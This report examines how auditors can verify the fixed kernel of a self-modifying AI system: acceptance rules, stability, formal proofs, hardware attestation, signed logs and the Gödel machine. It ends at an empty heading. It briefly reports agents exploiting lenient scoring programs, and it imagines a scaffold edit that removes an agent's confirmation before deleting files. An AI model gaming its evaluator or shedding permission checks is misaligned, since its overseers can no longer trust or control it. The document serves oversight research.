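# Auditing a self-modifying AI system: what an examination of its kernel can verify about the stability of meta-learning

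## What a kernel audit examines and what stability means

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own instructions, tools, learning procedure or model weights. The changed system then makes the next change. Research on such systems is recent and growing fast. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of them date from 2026. These systems are hard to audit because the version being examined may soon be replaced. But some of them contain a small part that the rest of the system cannot alter and that determines which changes are kept. An auditor can examine that part to find out what it guarantees about later versions.

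### A coding agent with a fixed kernel

One example of a self-modifying AI system is a program that repairs software bugs. It uses a large language model with frozen weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The scaffold, which many authors call the harness, surrounds the model and consists of a prompt, a shell, a file editor, a file of notes from earlier jobs, and the code that runs the model in a loop and stops it. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. The scaffold includes the improver, a procedure that reads the records of recent failures and proposes one change, such as a new search tool or an extra instruction in the prompt. It can also propose changes to itself.

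Each proposal goes to the kernel, a separate program that the agent has no permission to write to. The kernel builds the changed agent, runs it on 100 bugs with known repairs and counts the successes. Under its acceptance rule, the kernel keeps the change if the new version repairs more bugs than the current one, and otherwise discards it. The improver starts its next round from whichever version the kernel kept.

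This system has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent works on one bug by reading the error, editing the code, running the tests and trying again. The outer loop changes the scaffold on which the inner loop runs. Meta-learning is the general name for learning in which an outer loop changes the procedure that an inner loop uses on each task. In the textbook case, the inner loop trains a neural network and the outer loop tunes, say, its learning rate. The coding agent fits this definition more loosely because its weights never change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as a process that computes each new scaffold Σ from the earlier ones while the weights θ stay fixed (θₜ₊₁ = θₜ).

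The outer loop's reach depends on whether it can change itself. *Gödel Agent* (2024) writes an ordinary meta-learning agent as πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ), where π is the agent's policy, r is the feedback it gets, and I is the fixed learning algorithm that turns both into the next policy. A self-referential agent also updates I. The coding agent is of this type because its improver sits inside the editable scaffold.

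*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a real system close to this picture, a research agent that can edit its prompts, tools, skills, notes and improver, but not its kernel. The kernel first checks that a change touches at most 12 files, all in the editable part, and that the kernel's own files are identical byte for byte. Then it scores the changed version on two sets of tasks. It accepts the change if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. A person reviews any gain above 0.3. So far the kernel has judged one change that the system derived for itself, four lines of advice distilled from its own notes. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the kernel rejected the change because it raised the cost to 2.02 times the current version's. This single rejection is no evidence of how well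 such a kernel would work over hundreds of decisions.

Other systems use quite different acceptance rules. In *Exo* (2026), an agent can rewrite its own code mid-task, and a protected "guardian" activates the new version after checking, by default, only that it builds. *Ouroboros* (2026) has several models review each change that a coding agent makes to itself. An auditor therefore learns very little from knowing only that a system has a protected gate.

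### Where the word "kernel" comes from

The kernel of an operating system is the core program that controls the hardware and gives other programs access to memory and files. Security engineers have a related concept, the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that a system's security depends on. A bug inside it can endanger the whole system, but a bug outside it should not give an intruder more privileges than the security policy grants. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a *security kernel* must mediate all accesses, be protected from modification and be verifiable as correct.

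These conditions apply well to the coding agent. Every change has to pass through the gate, the agent must be unable to write to the gate, and the gate must be simple enough for someone to establish what it does. The first condition is easy to overlook. The agent writes notes that it reads on its next job, so if the notes file bypasses the gate, the agent's behaviour drifts between one decision and the next. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) separates edits to the code that manages memory from edits to the stored entries, and warns that shared state can spread a fault beyond the changed module.

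The third ancestor is the kernel of a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written by mathematicians. The documentation of one such program, Rocq, describes its kernel as a type checker, kept small so that users need to trust only the checker rather than the elaborate software that searches for proofs. In Lean, another proof assistant, bugs in the proof-writing tools do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks whatever those tools produce.

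That is the most attractive of the three models for an auditor, but the analogy is limited in an important way. A proof that passes the checker settles the theorem, whereas a change that passes the coding agent's kernel has only done well on 100 bugs. People want to know how the agent will do on other bugs, and what else it will do along the way. The kernel's code can be correct even if its acceptance rule measures the wrong thing.

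Papers on self-modifying AI use "kernel" in incompatible ways. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small, stable kernel with evolving plugins around it, much as above. The "loop kernel" of *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) includes both protected code and the mutable part that decides what to change. In *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the kernel is the part that makes the modifications, and the paper proves that any other kernel can replace it in at most three steps: store the new kernel as passive data, redirect the program's entry pointer to it, and overwrite the old one. An auditor would want to show that the audited system has no such route.

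"Kernel audit" has no standard definition either. The nearest established usage, as in SUSE's *Understanding Linux Audit*, refers to the logging of system events in Linux. In this report, the kernel is the part of a self-modifying system that is meant to stay fixed and that determines which changes to the rest of the system are kept. A kernel audit is an outside examination of the kernel and the limits it places on changes. It covers the write permissions, the acceptance rule, the tasks used for scoring, the log of past decisions, and the reachable set, which is every version of itself that the system can reach through changes its kernel allows.

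The kernel is meant to stay fixed, but people can change it even though the agent cannot. Ganesan repaired bugs in the kernel and three times added new search strategies to it by hand, and reports that the operator's changes were decisive for several results. An auditor who reads only the current kernel, and not its version history, would miss these changes.

### What can change, and what a kernel can hold fixed

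*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates four kinds of change. A system may correct its answer to the current task without any lasting change. It may change its retained state, such as weights, prompts, memory or tools, which affects later tasks. It may change its improver. Or it may change its evaluator, the mechanism that defines success. One system can do several of these at once.

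A kernel has no reason to fix the answer to a single task, since revising answers is the agent's job. It can freeze part of the retained state, such as the coding agent's weights, and filter another part, such as the scaffold. The designer can choose whether to fix the improver. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier agent that rewrites its own code, keeps the step that generates instructions for improvement fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit the improver but not the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the number of rounds. They remark that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware. Even the learner in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022), which can modify all its variables, including those that define the modifications, has a hard-coded architecture.

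The evaluator is the one item that a kernel of this kind must hold fixed, because an agent that can edit the scoring can pass any change it likes. As a compromise, the kernel can fix the procedure for admitting new evaluators. In one mode of Ganesan's system, one agent writes the scoring program for a new problem, the kernel tests the program on cases with known answers, and a second agent attacks it. In one of three runs, a program that scored in the wrong direction was admitted because the checks tested whether it accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked better solutions higher.

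Chen, Wang and Qu classify self-improvement by its evaluator. They call improvement bounded and convergent when the evaluator is fixed and external, and open-ended when the system also rewrites its own criteria. The distinction is useful, but "convergent" is too strong, because whether a system with a fixed evaluator converges depends on the acceptance rule and on how one defines convergence.

### Four senses of stability

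Numerical stability means that the learning process converges or stays within bounds and does not diverge. One way to get it is to make every change smaller than the last. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) does this for a system's goals. With G(t) for the goals at time t, d for a measure of distance between goals and N for the interval between changes, the requirement is

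d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1.

If the first shift has size 1 and c is 0.9, all the shifts together come to at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. (The paper asks for this shrinkage only on average, which is weaker.)

The coding agent has no such restraint. Suppose its improver doubles the number of attempts allowed per bug, and each doubling repairs one more bug out of the 100. The kernel keeps every doubling, and the running cost grows rapidly. Limiting the increase at each step only partly solves this. Ganesan's gate allows a cost of up to 1.5 times the current version's, so ten successive changes at the limit would multiply the cost by about 58. The tolerance of 0.03 on the scores can also add up, to a loss of 0.3 over ten changes, if each change is compared with the latest version rather than the original.

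Generalization stability means that after the changes the system still performs as well on new data as its tests suggest. The coding agent loses this stability if the improver fills the prompt with tricks for the few software libraries that appear in the 100 bugs. Its score on those bugs climbs from 60 to 80, but it still repairs only 60 in 100 new bugs. Chen and colleagues cite two similar published cases. In a study of self-play, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on a hidden test did not change. In a robotics study, changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

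The usual protection is a set of held-out tasks, which Chen and colleagues define as tasks that played no part in selecting changes. The second task set in Ganesan's kernel is called held-out but doesn't meet this definition, because the gate uses it in every decision. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds a condition on the kernel itself. When an agent can change the set of candidates, good results on a validation set certify an improvement only if the set it can reach stays limited in capacity, which is roughly the variety of behaviour that its members can express.

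Behavioural stability means that specified behaviour, such as respecting permissions, survives the changes. *Layered Mutability* (2026) frames this as whether an agent can adapt while staying within the assumptions under which somebody authorized it to act. Suppose the coding agent at first asks its user before deleting files outside the project. With a proposed edit that removes this step, the agent wastes less time and fixes two more bugs. The kernel applies its rule correctly and keeps the edit, because the rule does not cover permissions. *Layered Mutability* also describes a ratchet, in which later changes build on the faulty one, so a correction achieves less the longer people wait to intervene.

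Bounded growth means that each further round of change brings a smaller gain than the last. A developer may want a system that fails this condition, but an auditor's assessment of what such a system can do goes out of date faster and faster. The coding agent would fail if ten rounds of change lengthened the jobs it can finish by ten minutes, the next ten rounds by twenty, and the ten after that by forty. Its kernel might never detect the trend, because gains in a score capped at 100 must shrink near the top, however capable the agent becomes. Shrinking gains also do not guarantee a ceiling. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, though slowly, whereas gains that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total. Zhang and colleagues write that their own results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

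A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose that after 60 rounds no further proposal passes the coding agent's kernel. The scaffold has stopped changing and the gains have fallen to zero, so numerical stability and bounded growth both appear fine. Its score also holds up on new bugs. But the agent deletes files without asking, because a change in round 12 removed the request for confirmation. The opposite can also happen, since an agent that has memorized the test set can still be careful about permissions. The contraction condition on goals shows the same gap mathematically. Goals that move a total distance of 10 and then stop have converged, perhaps far from where their designers set them.

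There are still links between these senses of stability. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proves that, under certain conditions on how the system trains, capping the accumulated size of the learning steps keeps the gap between test performance and performance on new data small. A numerical limit can therefore ensure some generalization. The theorem covers changes to the learning algorithm with the architecture held fixed.

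### Access, and systems without a kernel

How much of this an auditor can check depends on access. Black-box access only lets the auditor send the system queries and read its answers, while white-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and the code.

Zhang and colleagues published the code of their coding agent, which runs on closed models from outside suppliers. A reader can therefore study the scaffold and the kernel line by line but can only query the model. An audit with this access could establish what the acceptance rule is, but auditors would still need to test what the model would do with a permission it has not yet been given.

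Companies develop today's large models in pipelines where people choose the research questions and review results, rather than in a loop with a single kernel of this kind. Chen, Wang and Qu relay Anthropic's report that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing which problems matter remained a bottleneck. They caution that outsiders know about such practices only from what the companies publish. No single program in such a pipeline checks every change to data, code and weights, so the first condition for a security kernel is not met. An outside examiner of such a pipeline, such as the evaluation organisation METR in its work at Anthropic, has the company's procedures to examine as well as its software.

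## Proving properties of the fixed kernel

In a self-modifying system, a mathematical proof is most realistic for the kernel, because it stays fixed and is often short. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding how arbitrary programs behave, but people can prove properties of a particular program, especially one they wrote with the proof in mind.

### How formal verification works

Consider the bug-repairing agent again, and suppose its kernel should accept only changes to files in the scaffold folder. The verifier begins with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Here it could be:

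for every proposal p, if accept(p) = true, then every file that p changes lies in the scaffold folder.

The verifier then derives this statement from the kernel's code. Suppose the function *accept* goes through the list of changed files and returns false as soon as it finds a path outside the folder. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. The statement holds trivially for an empty list. If it holds for lists of n files, it also holds for n + 1, because the function checks the extra file before it can return true. The proof covers every proposal the improver could make, while testing covers only the proposals tested.

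Long proofs tend to contain mistakes, so verifiers write them in a formal language and have a proof checker such as Lean's test each step. An auditor can run the checker instead of following the proof, but a human still has to read the specification and the assumptions carefully, because no checker can test whether the specification captures what people wanted.

The proof in this example assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that the processor executes it correctly. It also assumes that a path inside the folder leads to a file inside the folder, which is false on systems where a link can redirect one path to another. The verifier must either prove more about the file system or add a runtime check for links.

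In 2009 Klein and colleagues published a proof that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, matches its specification. In Necula's proof-carrying code, from 1997, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the host's safety policy. The host verifies the proof with a small checker before running the program, so it doesn't need to trust the supplier. Both methods could help with a self-modifying system, the first to verify the fixed kernel in advance and the second to check new code from the improver, which nobody has much reason to trust.

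### L3M, a runtime with machine-checked limits

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to AI agents. L3M is a runtime, the software that carries out a language model's requests to edit files, contact websites or start further agents. Eisenach and colleagues developed it at Amazon in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the main theorems are about checks in the code that actually runs.

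Each agent in L3M has a grant, a record of its permissions, such as which folders it may write to and which websites it may contact. A person writes the first grant. When the agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each permission in the grant. Every operation on the outside world needs a token as an input, and only one module of the program can create tokens of a given kind. Code to fetch a web page does not compile without a network token. The designers assume that hostile text may take over the model completely, and they ask only what the model could then do.

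The paper's table of headline guarantees lists seven theorems and what each one rests on. This is usually "the kernel", meaning Lean's proof checker, not an agent's kernel.

One guarantee is that a child agent never starts with more authority than its parent. When an agent starts a child, it requests a grant for it. The runtime compares the request with the parent's own grant, permission by permission, and refuses it if any permission exceeds the parent's. No agent can issue a grant to itself. For one parent and one child, the proof relies only on Lean's checker.

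In a tree of agents, a helper gets access to its parent's own branches in the version-control system Git, which the parent's stored grant does not list. The one-line version of the guarantee, that every descendant stays within the first agent's stored grant, would therefore mislead an auditor. It is false one level down, and Eisenach and colleagues prove a counterexample. They also prove that each descendant stays within the first grant plus the branches and mail access that belong to its ancestors. An agent can still end up with more access than its direct parent, because a grandparent may also issue grants. The theorem stops applying once a person issues a new grant partway down the tree.

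Budgets count calls to the model, and a parent lends part of its own budget to each child. For one round of lending, the theorem is

(sum of the children's budgets) + (what the parent has left) ≤ (the parent's budget).

If an agent with 100 calls lends 30 and 50 to its children, it keeps at most 20, and the runtime rejects a further loan of 25. But the theorem covers only one round of lending. In a long run, children finish, return their loans and borrow again, and the team has not yet proved that the accounts always balance across these transactions.

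The guarantee closest to self-modification concerns tools that agents write for themselves. For example, an agent that keeps opening every file in a folder to collect the to-do comments can write a small Lean program to do this and add it to its tools. The runtime first confirms that the program has a restricted form and uses no unsafe building blocks, such as a home-made token or an extra axiom. It then checks the program's type, which must declare every kind of access the program uses. Finally, it offers the program to the agent only if the agent already holds the matching tokens, so the new tool gives the agent no new permissions. This resembles proof-carrying code, except that the program's type takes the place of the attached proof.

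The theorem behind this guarantee proves that an admitted program directly names only approved components. It does not cover the part of Lean that loads the program or the code that ultimately accesses the file system. Eisenach and colleagues argue for full confinement from the system's design and support the argument with tests.

A fourth guarantee is that the runtime can undo a file edit by restoring the exact earlier bytes, provided that Git's storage returns what the runtime put into it. This condition is a hypothesis of the theorem, which makes it harder to overlook than a sentence in a manual. Auditors could reasonably ask other developers to state their assumptions the same way. Restoring a file does not help with data that has already left the machine.

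All of this depends on software that the team trusts without proof, including Lean's checker and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel and Git. The theorems concern individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the checks combine into a safe runtime, and they state that no theorem covers an entire session.

Agents can also work on L3M's own source code. A change that violates one of the theorems will not build unless it also rewrites the theorem into something weaker. The team concludes that somebody other than the improving agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria. A successful build therefore means little to an auditor until they have compared the theorem statements and assumptions with those of the previous version.

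The restrictions reduced the number of tasks the agents could solve. The team ran 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with the same model (Claude Opus 5) and three attempts per task. With a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands, and no review of its use, L3M's agents solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. Without the shell, using only tools whose effects can be undone by the runtime or are limited in advance by a token, they solved 27.0%. The number of successful attempts fell by almost half, from 34 to 18. Eisenach and colleagues' figure of about two thirds of what the shell delivers compares only the tasks solved at least once. Letting agents load their own tools raised that rate from 24.3% to 27.0%, a difference of one task.

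Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% of the tasks with its permission checks off. The team attributes Claude Code's lead over their own system, L3M, to a lack of tuning in L3M. They also had a second model review each shell command, which left the success rate roughly unchanged, at 40.5% and 43.2% in two settings, but increased model calls by about 85%. These experiments measure how working under the theorems' constraints affects performance, not whether the theorems hold.

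### Trusted and verified

A component of the trusted computing base is called "trusted" because the system depends on it, whatever its quality. A component is verified if someone has proved that it meets a specification, and many trusted kernels have no such proof.

The Infinity Machine, Ganesan's research agent, has a fixed kernel that rejects any edit to its own files. The kernel also controls the scoring programs, the hidden test data and the archive of past versions. Agents work in containers that hold neither the kernel's code nor the hidden data. The kernel scores their solutions in a separate container and keeps its own record of the tools they used, so it never has to rely on the agents' reports.

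This is sensible engineering, but it comes without a proof, and the kernel has had bugs. Two of its routines processed only top-level runs, so the first 16 problem runs were never saved to the system's memory. Ganesan saw no attempt by an agent to leave its container or read hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for one. A verifier could prove parts of such a kernel correct. For example, "an accepted change leaves the kernel's files untouched" is a clear specification, like the one in the folder example. But "the score rewards the right thing" is too vague to serve as a specification, and agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times.

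PunkGo, developed by Jing Zhang, is a different kind of kernel that records what AI agents do on a personal computer. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) lists five properties that the kernel should always have, including that its log only grows and that no agent acts outside its declared targets. Each property comes with a short proof sketch in prose and a test. The test of the permission limits covered seven situations, and the kernel handled all of them correctly.

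However, the paper's first assumption is that the kernel's code correctly implements the protocol, so the proof sketches cover only the protocol. Zhang lists machine-checked verification as future work, yet the paper calls PunkGo a "verified kernel" when comparing it with another system. An auditor who sees that phrase should ask who proved what, against which specification, and which checker accepted the proof.

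L3M also depends on trust. Verification replaces trust in a large body of code with trust in a checker, a specification and some assumptions. In L3M, the comparison of grants has been verified, but the program loader's code must still be trusted.

### Is the audited kernel the one that is running?

An auditor reads source code, but the machine may be running something else, through oversight or deceit. The basic tool for detecting this is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash. The auditor can compile the kernel from the code they examined, hash the compiled program and compare that hash with the hash of the program on the machine.

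If the operator's software computes that last hash, the auditor has only the operator's word for it. With hardware attestation, the processor computes it instead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on current chips. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine so even the computer's operator cannot read or alter it. At launch, the processor measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The graphics chips supply their own signed report. A remote auditor checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the expected one.

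A measurement at launch does not cover code that a self-modifying system loads later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme from the company EQTY for covering this later code. The hardware keys sign a record of the initial software together with a session key, which then signs any code or data that the machine loads for training. In the bug-repairing agent, the kernel's hash should stay constant from round to round, while the log gains a new hash for each version of the scaffold.

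Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct, since a faulty kernel has a valid hash too. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its strength depends on the hardware's implementation, an up-to-date list of expected measurements, and trust in the manufacturer.

The slowdown is now modest on recent hardware. On a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for well-configured inference (running a trained model) and 10–13% for training. With poorly configured software, it was 30–40%. Both work for the company Confidential.ai, and they assumed the hardware was secure. Older machines are less suitable. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) calls full training inside a protected processor often impractical, and proposes a compromise in which the protected processor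 holds the model and recomputes a random sample of the work that ordinary graphics chips do.

Hashing a large model's weights also takes time, because the data normally has to pass through the CPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU and tying the result to the same hardware attestation.

### Logs that reveal tampering

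An audit also depends on the record of past decisions, which an operator could edit if it were an ordinary file. PunkGo stores its log in a Merkle tree, a structure also used for website certificates. The kernel hashes every entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root. Editing an old entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the kernel needs to supply only one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so the proof contains 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total.

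In one test, Zhang changed an old entry directly in storage, and the check against the original root failed, as it should. The median time to record an action was about 1.3 milliseconds or less, and the kernel handled around 400 actions per second, which is ample for a system that changes itself a few times a day.

This evidence has limits that matter for a kernel audit. Someone outside the machine has to know the root, because the guarantee does not hold against a person with full control of the computer. PunkGo can export signed roots but does not yet publish them anywhere. It also records what agents claim to have done without verifying it. When an agent reports that it ran a command, the kernel checks the report's format but not whether the command ran. The log also omits refused actions. A log of self-modifications should include rejected proposals, because a good score is weaker evidence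 after a hundred failed attempts than after one.

### Which update produced these weights?

For the bug-repairing agent, an auditor can check each update exactly. The logged change is text, and applying it to the old scaffold must produce the new one, with a matching hash. The hash of the frozen weights must stay the same throughout. The test results are harder to confirm because the model's answers vary from run to run.

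Systems that retrain their own weights pose a much harder problem. One step of training computes

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ),

where θ stands for the weights, d for a batch of data and s for the internal state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A run can consist of many thousands of such steps.

The direct approach is to repeat some steps and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing this in a data centre that both parties trust, with chips that occasionally save a signed snapshot of the weights. But *OVIG* (2026) points out that bit-for-bit repetition is hard to arrange in training environments optimized for speed. Its method compares gradients (the computed directions of change) and tolerates the small differences that arise between machines even when they do the computation as claimed.

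Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine replay with a signed log. At each step, their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the data, and chains these records together. It then replays a random sample of the steps. If it replays each step independently with probability p, then k false records all go undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1%, 500 false records would all go undetected about 0.7% of the time, but a single one would go undetected 99% of the time. The weight fingerprints are meant to make small, isolated falsifications harder. Part of the fast version's guarantee also rests on an unproved assumption that the trainer cannot forge or modify the obfuscated program it uses.

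A zero-knowledge proof avoids both the replay and any disclosure. The trainer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties them to particular weights, and supplies a short proof that the computation followed the declared procedure. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds without seeing the weights. Producing it is the difficult part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover has to redo the computation in exact arithmetic, such as whole numbers modulo a prime, and account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, one such system allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip only because the software processes one layer at a time.

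The step-by-step proofs at this scale cover low-rank fine-tuning, in which the large model stays fixed and training changes only a small set of added weights. Two such systems are VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues review, and the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). Proving all of a large model's training is much further off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the difficulty to training's length and randomness and the state it carries from step to step.

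*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by leaving the training history out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves what score the committed weights achieve on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the trainer cannot adapt the weights to the test. This would suit a kernel with a held-out test, but it does not show which update produced the weights. The reported times cover the network's main operations, and the proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to integers.

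| Evidence | What it covers | Largest reported scale | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | The software loaded at launch | Training on 8 GPUs | 10–13% slower |
| Signed log with replay (Liu and Sharma) | Training steps, by sampling | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time, 11% more memory |
| VeriLoRA (Xia and colleagues) | Every low-rank fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times the step itself |
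| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Every low-rank fine-tuning step | Model size not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | The score of finished weights | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for a 512-token text |

These figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only roughly comparable. Proving a run of 10,000 steps would take two weeks at 122 seconds per step, or two days at 17 seconds. Such delays may be acceptable for an occasional, highly important update. For a system that retrains itself every few hours, replay and attested hardware are currently the only realistic options.

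### Permissions and good behaviour

All these methods limit what a change may touch or establish which computation took place, but none shows that a change makes the system learn better or behave well. A proof of training is equally valid when the training step ruins the model, and L3M will accept a to-do counter that counts wrongly, because L3M's theorem covers only access. Eisenach and colleagues outline how agents in L3M could improve one another's prompts and tools, but they report no measured gain.

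Limits on access secure part of behavioural stability. Suppose the bug-repairing agent has lost the instruction to ask before deleting files outside the project. If its grant covers only the project folder, and the runtime enforces the grant, the agent cannot delete those files, however its prompt has changed. This holds for every version in the reachable set, including versions that nobody has tested. The agent can still delete the wrong files inside the project. This kind of proof cannot cover a rule against deleting "anything the user still needs", because nobody knows how to write that rule as a condition on file paths.

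Similarly, budgets only partly ensure bounded growth. A cap on model calls limits how many calls the system makes in each round, but not how much it gains from each one. Generalization is harder to prove, because whether a score of 80 on the kernel's 100 bugs carries over to new bugs depends on the model and the bugs, and the kernel's specification describes neither. Researchers do verify some properties of neural networks directly, with separate methods. A theorem that guarantees improvement would have to cover the future performance of the changed system. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, requires such a theorem.

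## Limits on proving that a self-modified successor is sound

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), can rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. If someone could build one with true axioms, an auditor would have little reason to test each new version, because every version would come with a theorem about its value. Later work in logic and decision theory has found serious obstacles to this plan, though some disappear if the system keeps a kernel that it cannot rewrite.

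### How the Gödel machine works

The machine runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher. The solver acts on the environment and may be quite bad at it. The searcher works from axioms stored in the machine's own memory. These axioms specify the initial software (including the searcher), how each hardware instruction changes the memory, how the environment may behave, what resources each action uses, and the utility function u that the machine should maximize, which is typically the expected sum of future rewards. The self-description isn't circular, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

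The search then goes as follows.

1. The searcher runs many small programs, each for a limited time. Each one proposes a rewrite, called *switchprog*, and builds a proof about it.
2. A small program can lengthen its proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule or recording a reading of the machine's own memory, so it cannot insert an invalid step.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which has the form

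   u(run switchprog at time t₁) > u(keep the current software at time t₁).

4. If it is, and time t₁ has not yet passed, the machine hands control to switchprog. This may overwrite everything except the parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It may even overwrite the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite made this way is globally optimal, in the sense that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This follows because the option of keeping the current software includes everything that software might still discover. A proof that switching has higher utility therefore also proves that waiting for something better is not worth it. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the result will be good by any outside standard.

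The theorem has two stated conditions, that the utility function u can be written as a formula and that the axioms are consistent. An auditor should add a third, that the axioms are true, because consistent axioms can still be false. If the axioms wrongly state that every disk has a backup, the machine might prove that deleting files to save space is useful, and the theorem would hold even though the user lost their only copy.

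The guarantee that the search is optimal also ignores constant factors, as the usual notation for computing time does, and these factors can be very large. If some small program could produce the proof in f steps, the search needs at most about f/P steps, where P is the probability it assigned to that program in advance. For a program of 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of 10, P is 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take 10²⁰ times as long as the program.

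The Gödel machine has no permanent kernel. Schmidhuber counts this as an advantage because no fixed part can permanently limit the machine. The machine can even replace its utility function, provided the new one is better by the standard of the old one. If the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time. An auditor could therefore approve the acceptance rule in one version and find that it has been legitimately removed from the next.

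Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems one should add as axioms to make a Gödel machine practical. In 2011 and 2012, he and Steunebrink worked on an implementation. They studied programming languages in which a running program can inspect and change itself, and described the technical difficulties. Their work produced designs, but no machine that used proofs to improve itself. Later agents that borrow the name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep changes that perform well in tests, without requiring a proof.

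### Rice's theorem and the price of demanding proof

No general method exists for a kernel to examine a rewrite and decide whether it will behave well. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is *behavioural* if it depends only on what a program does and not on how it is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

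Suppose a kernel could decide, for every rewrite of the bug-repairing agent, whether the rewrite has the property "never deletes a file outside the project folder". For any program Q, one could submit a rewrite that runs Q in a simulation and, if Q finishes, deletes a file outside the folder. This rewrite is safe exactly when Q runs forever, so the kernel's verdict would settle whether Q ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle this for all programs, so no such kernel can exist.

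Despite the theorem, a kernel can decide the question for many particular programs, and a runtime such as L3M can block the deletion whatever the code attempts. The theorem also concerns infinitely many possible inputs, which Schmidhuber points out are irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. This finite limit helps less in practice than it seems to, because a single megabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 million possible states, far too many to check.

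The kernel can avoid this problem by requiring a proof that each rewrite has the property, as in proof-carrying code, instead of trying to decide this itself. It rejects a rewrite if the proof is missing or fails. If the axioms are true, every rewrite it accepts has the property.

The kernel also rejects some safe rewrites because, for any sound set of axioms that a machine can list, some safe rewrites have no proof. Suppose every safe rewrite had one. The kernel could then search through all possible proofs while simulating the rewrite on one input after another. Eventually it would either find a proof that the rewrite is safe or see the rewrite delete something it shouldn't. The kernel could therefore always determine whether a rewrite is safe, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

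In practice, this argument probably matters less than two more ordinary ways of missing useful changes. Many useful changes have a proof that nobody finds in time. Others, such as a sentence in the prompt that makes a language model read error messages more carefully, are useful for reasons that no available axioms capture. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, humans cannot do much about it either, but people often adopt changes because they worked in trials. The Gödel machine can learn from trials too, but only if its axioms are rich enough to prove a theorem about expected utility from the results.

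### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

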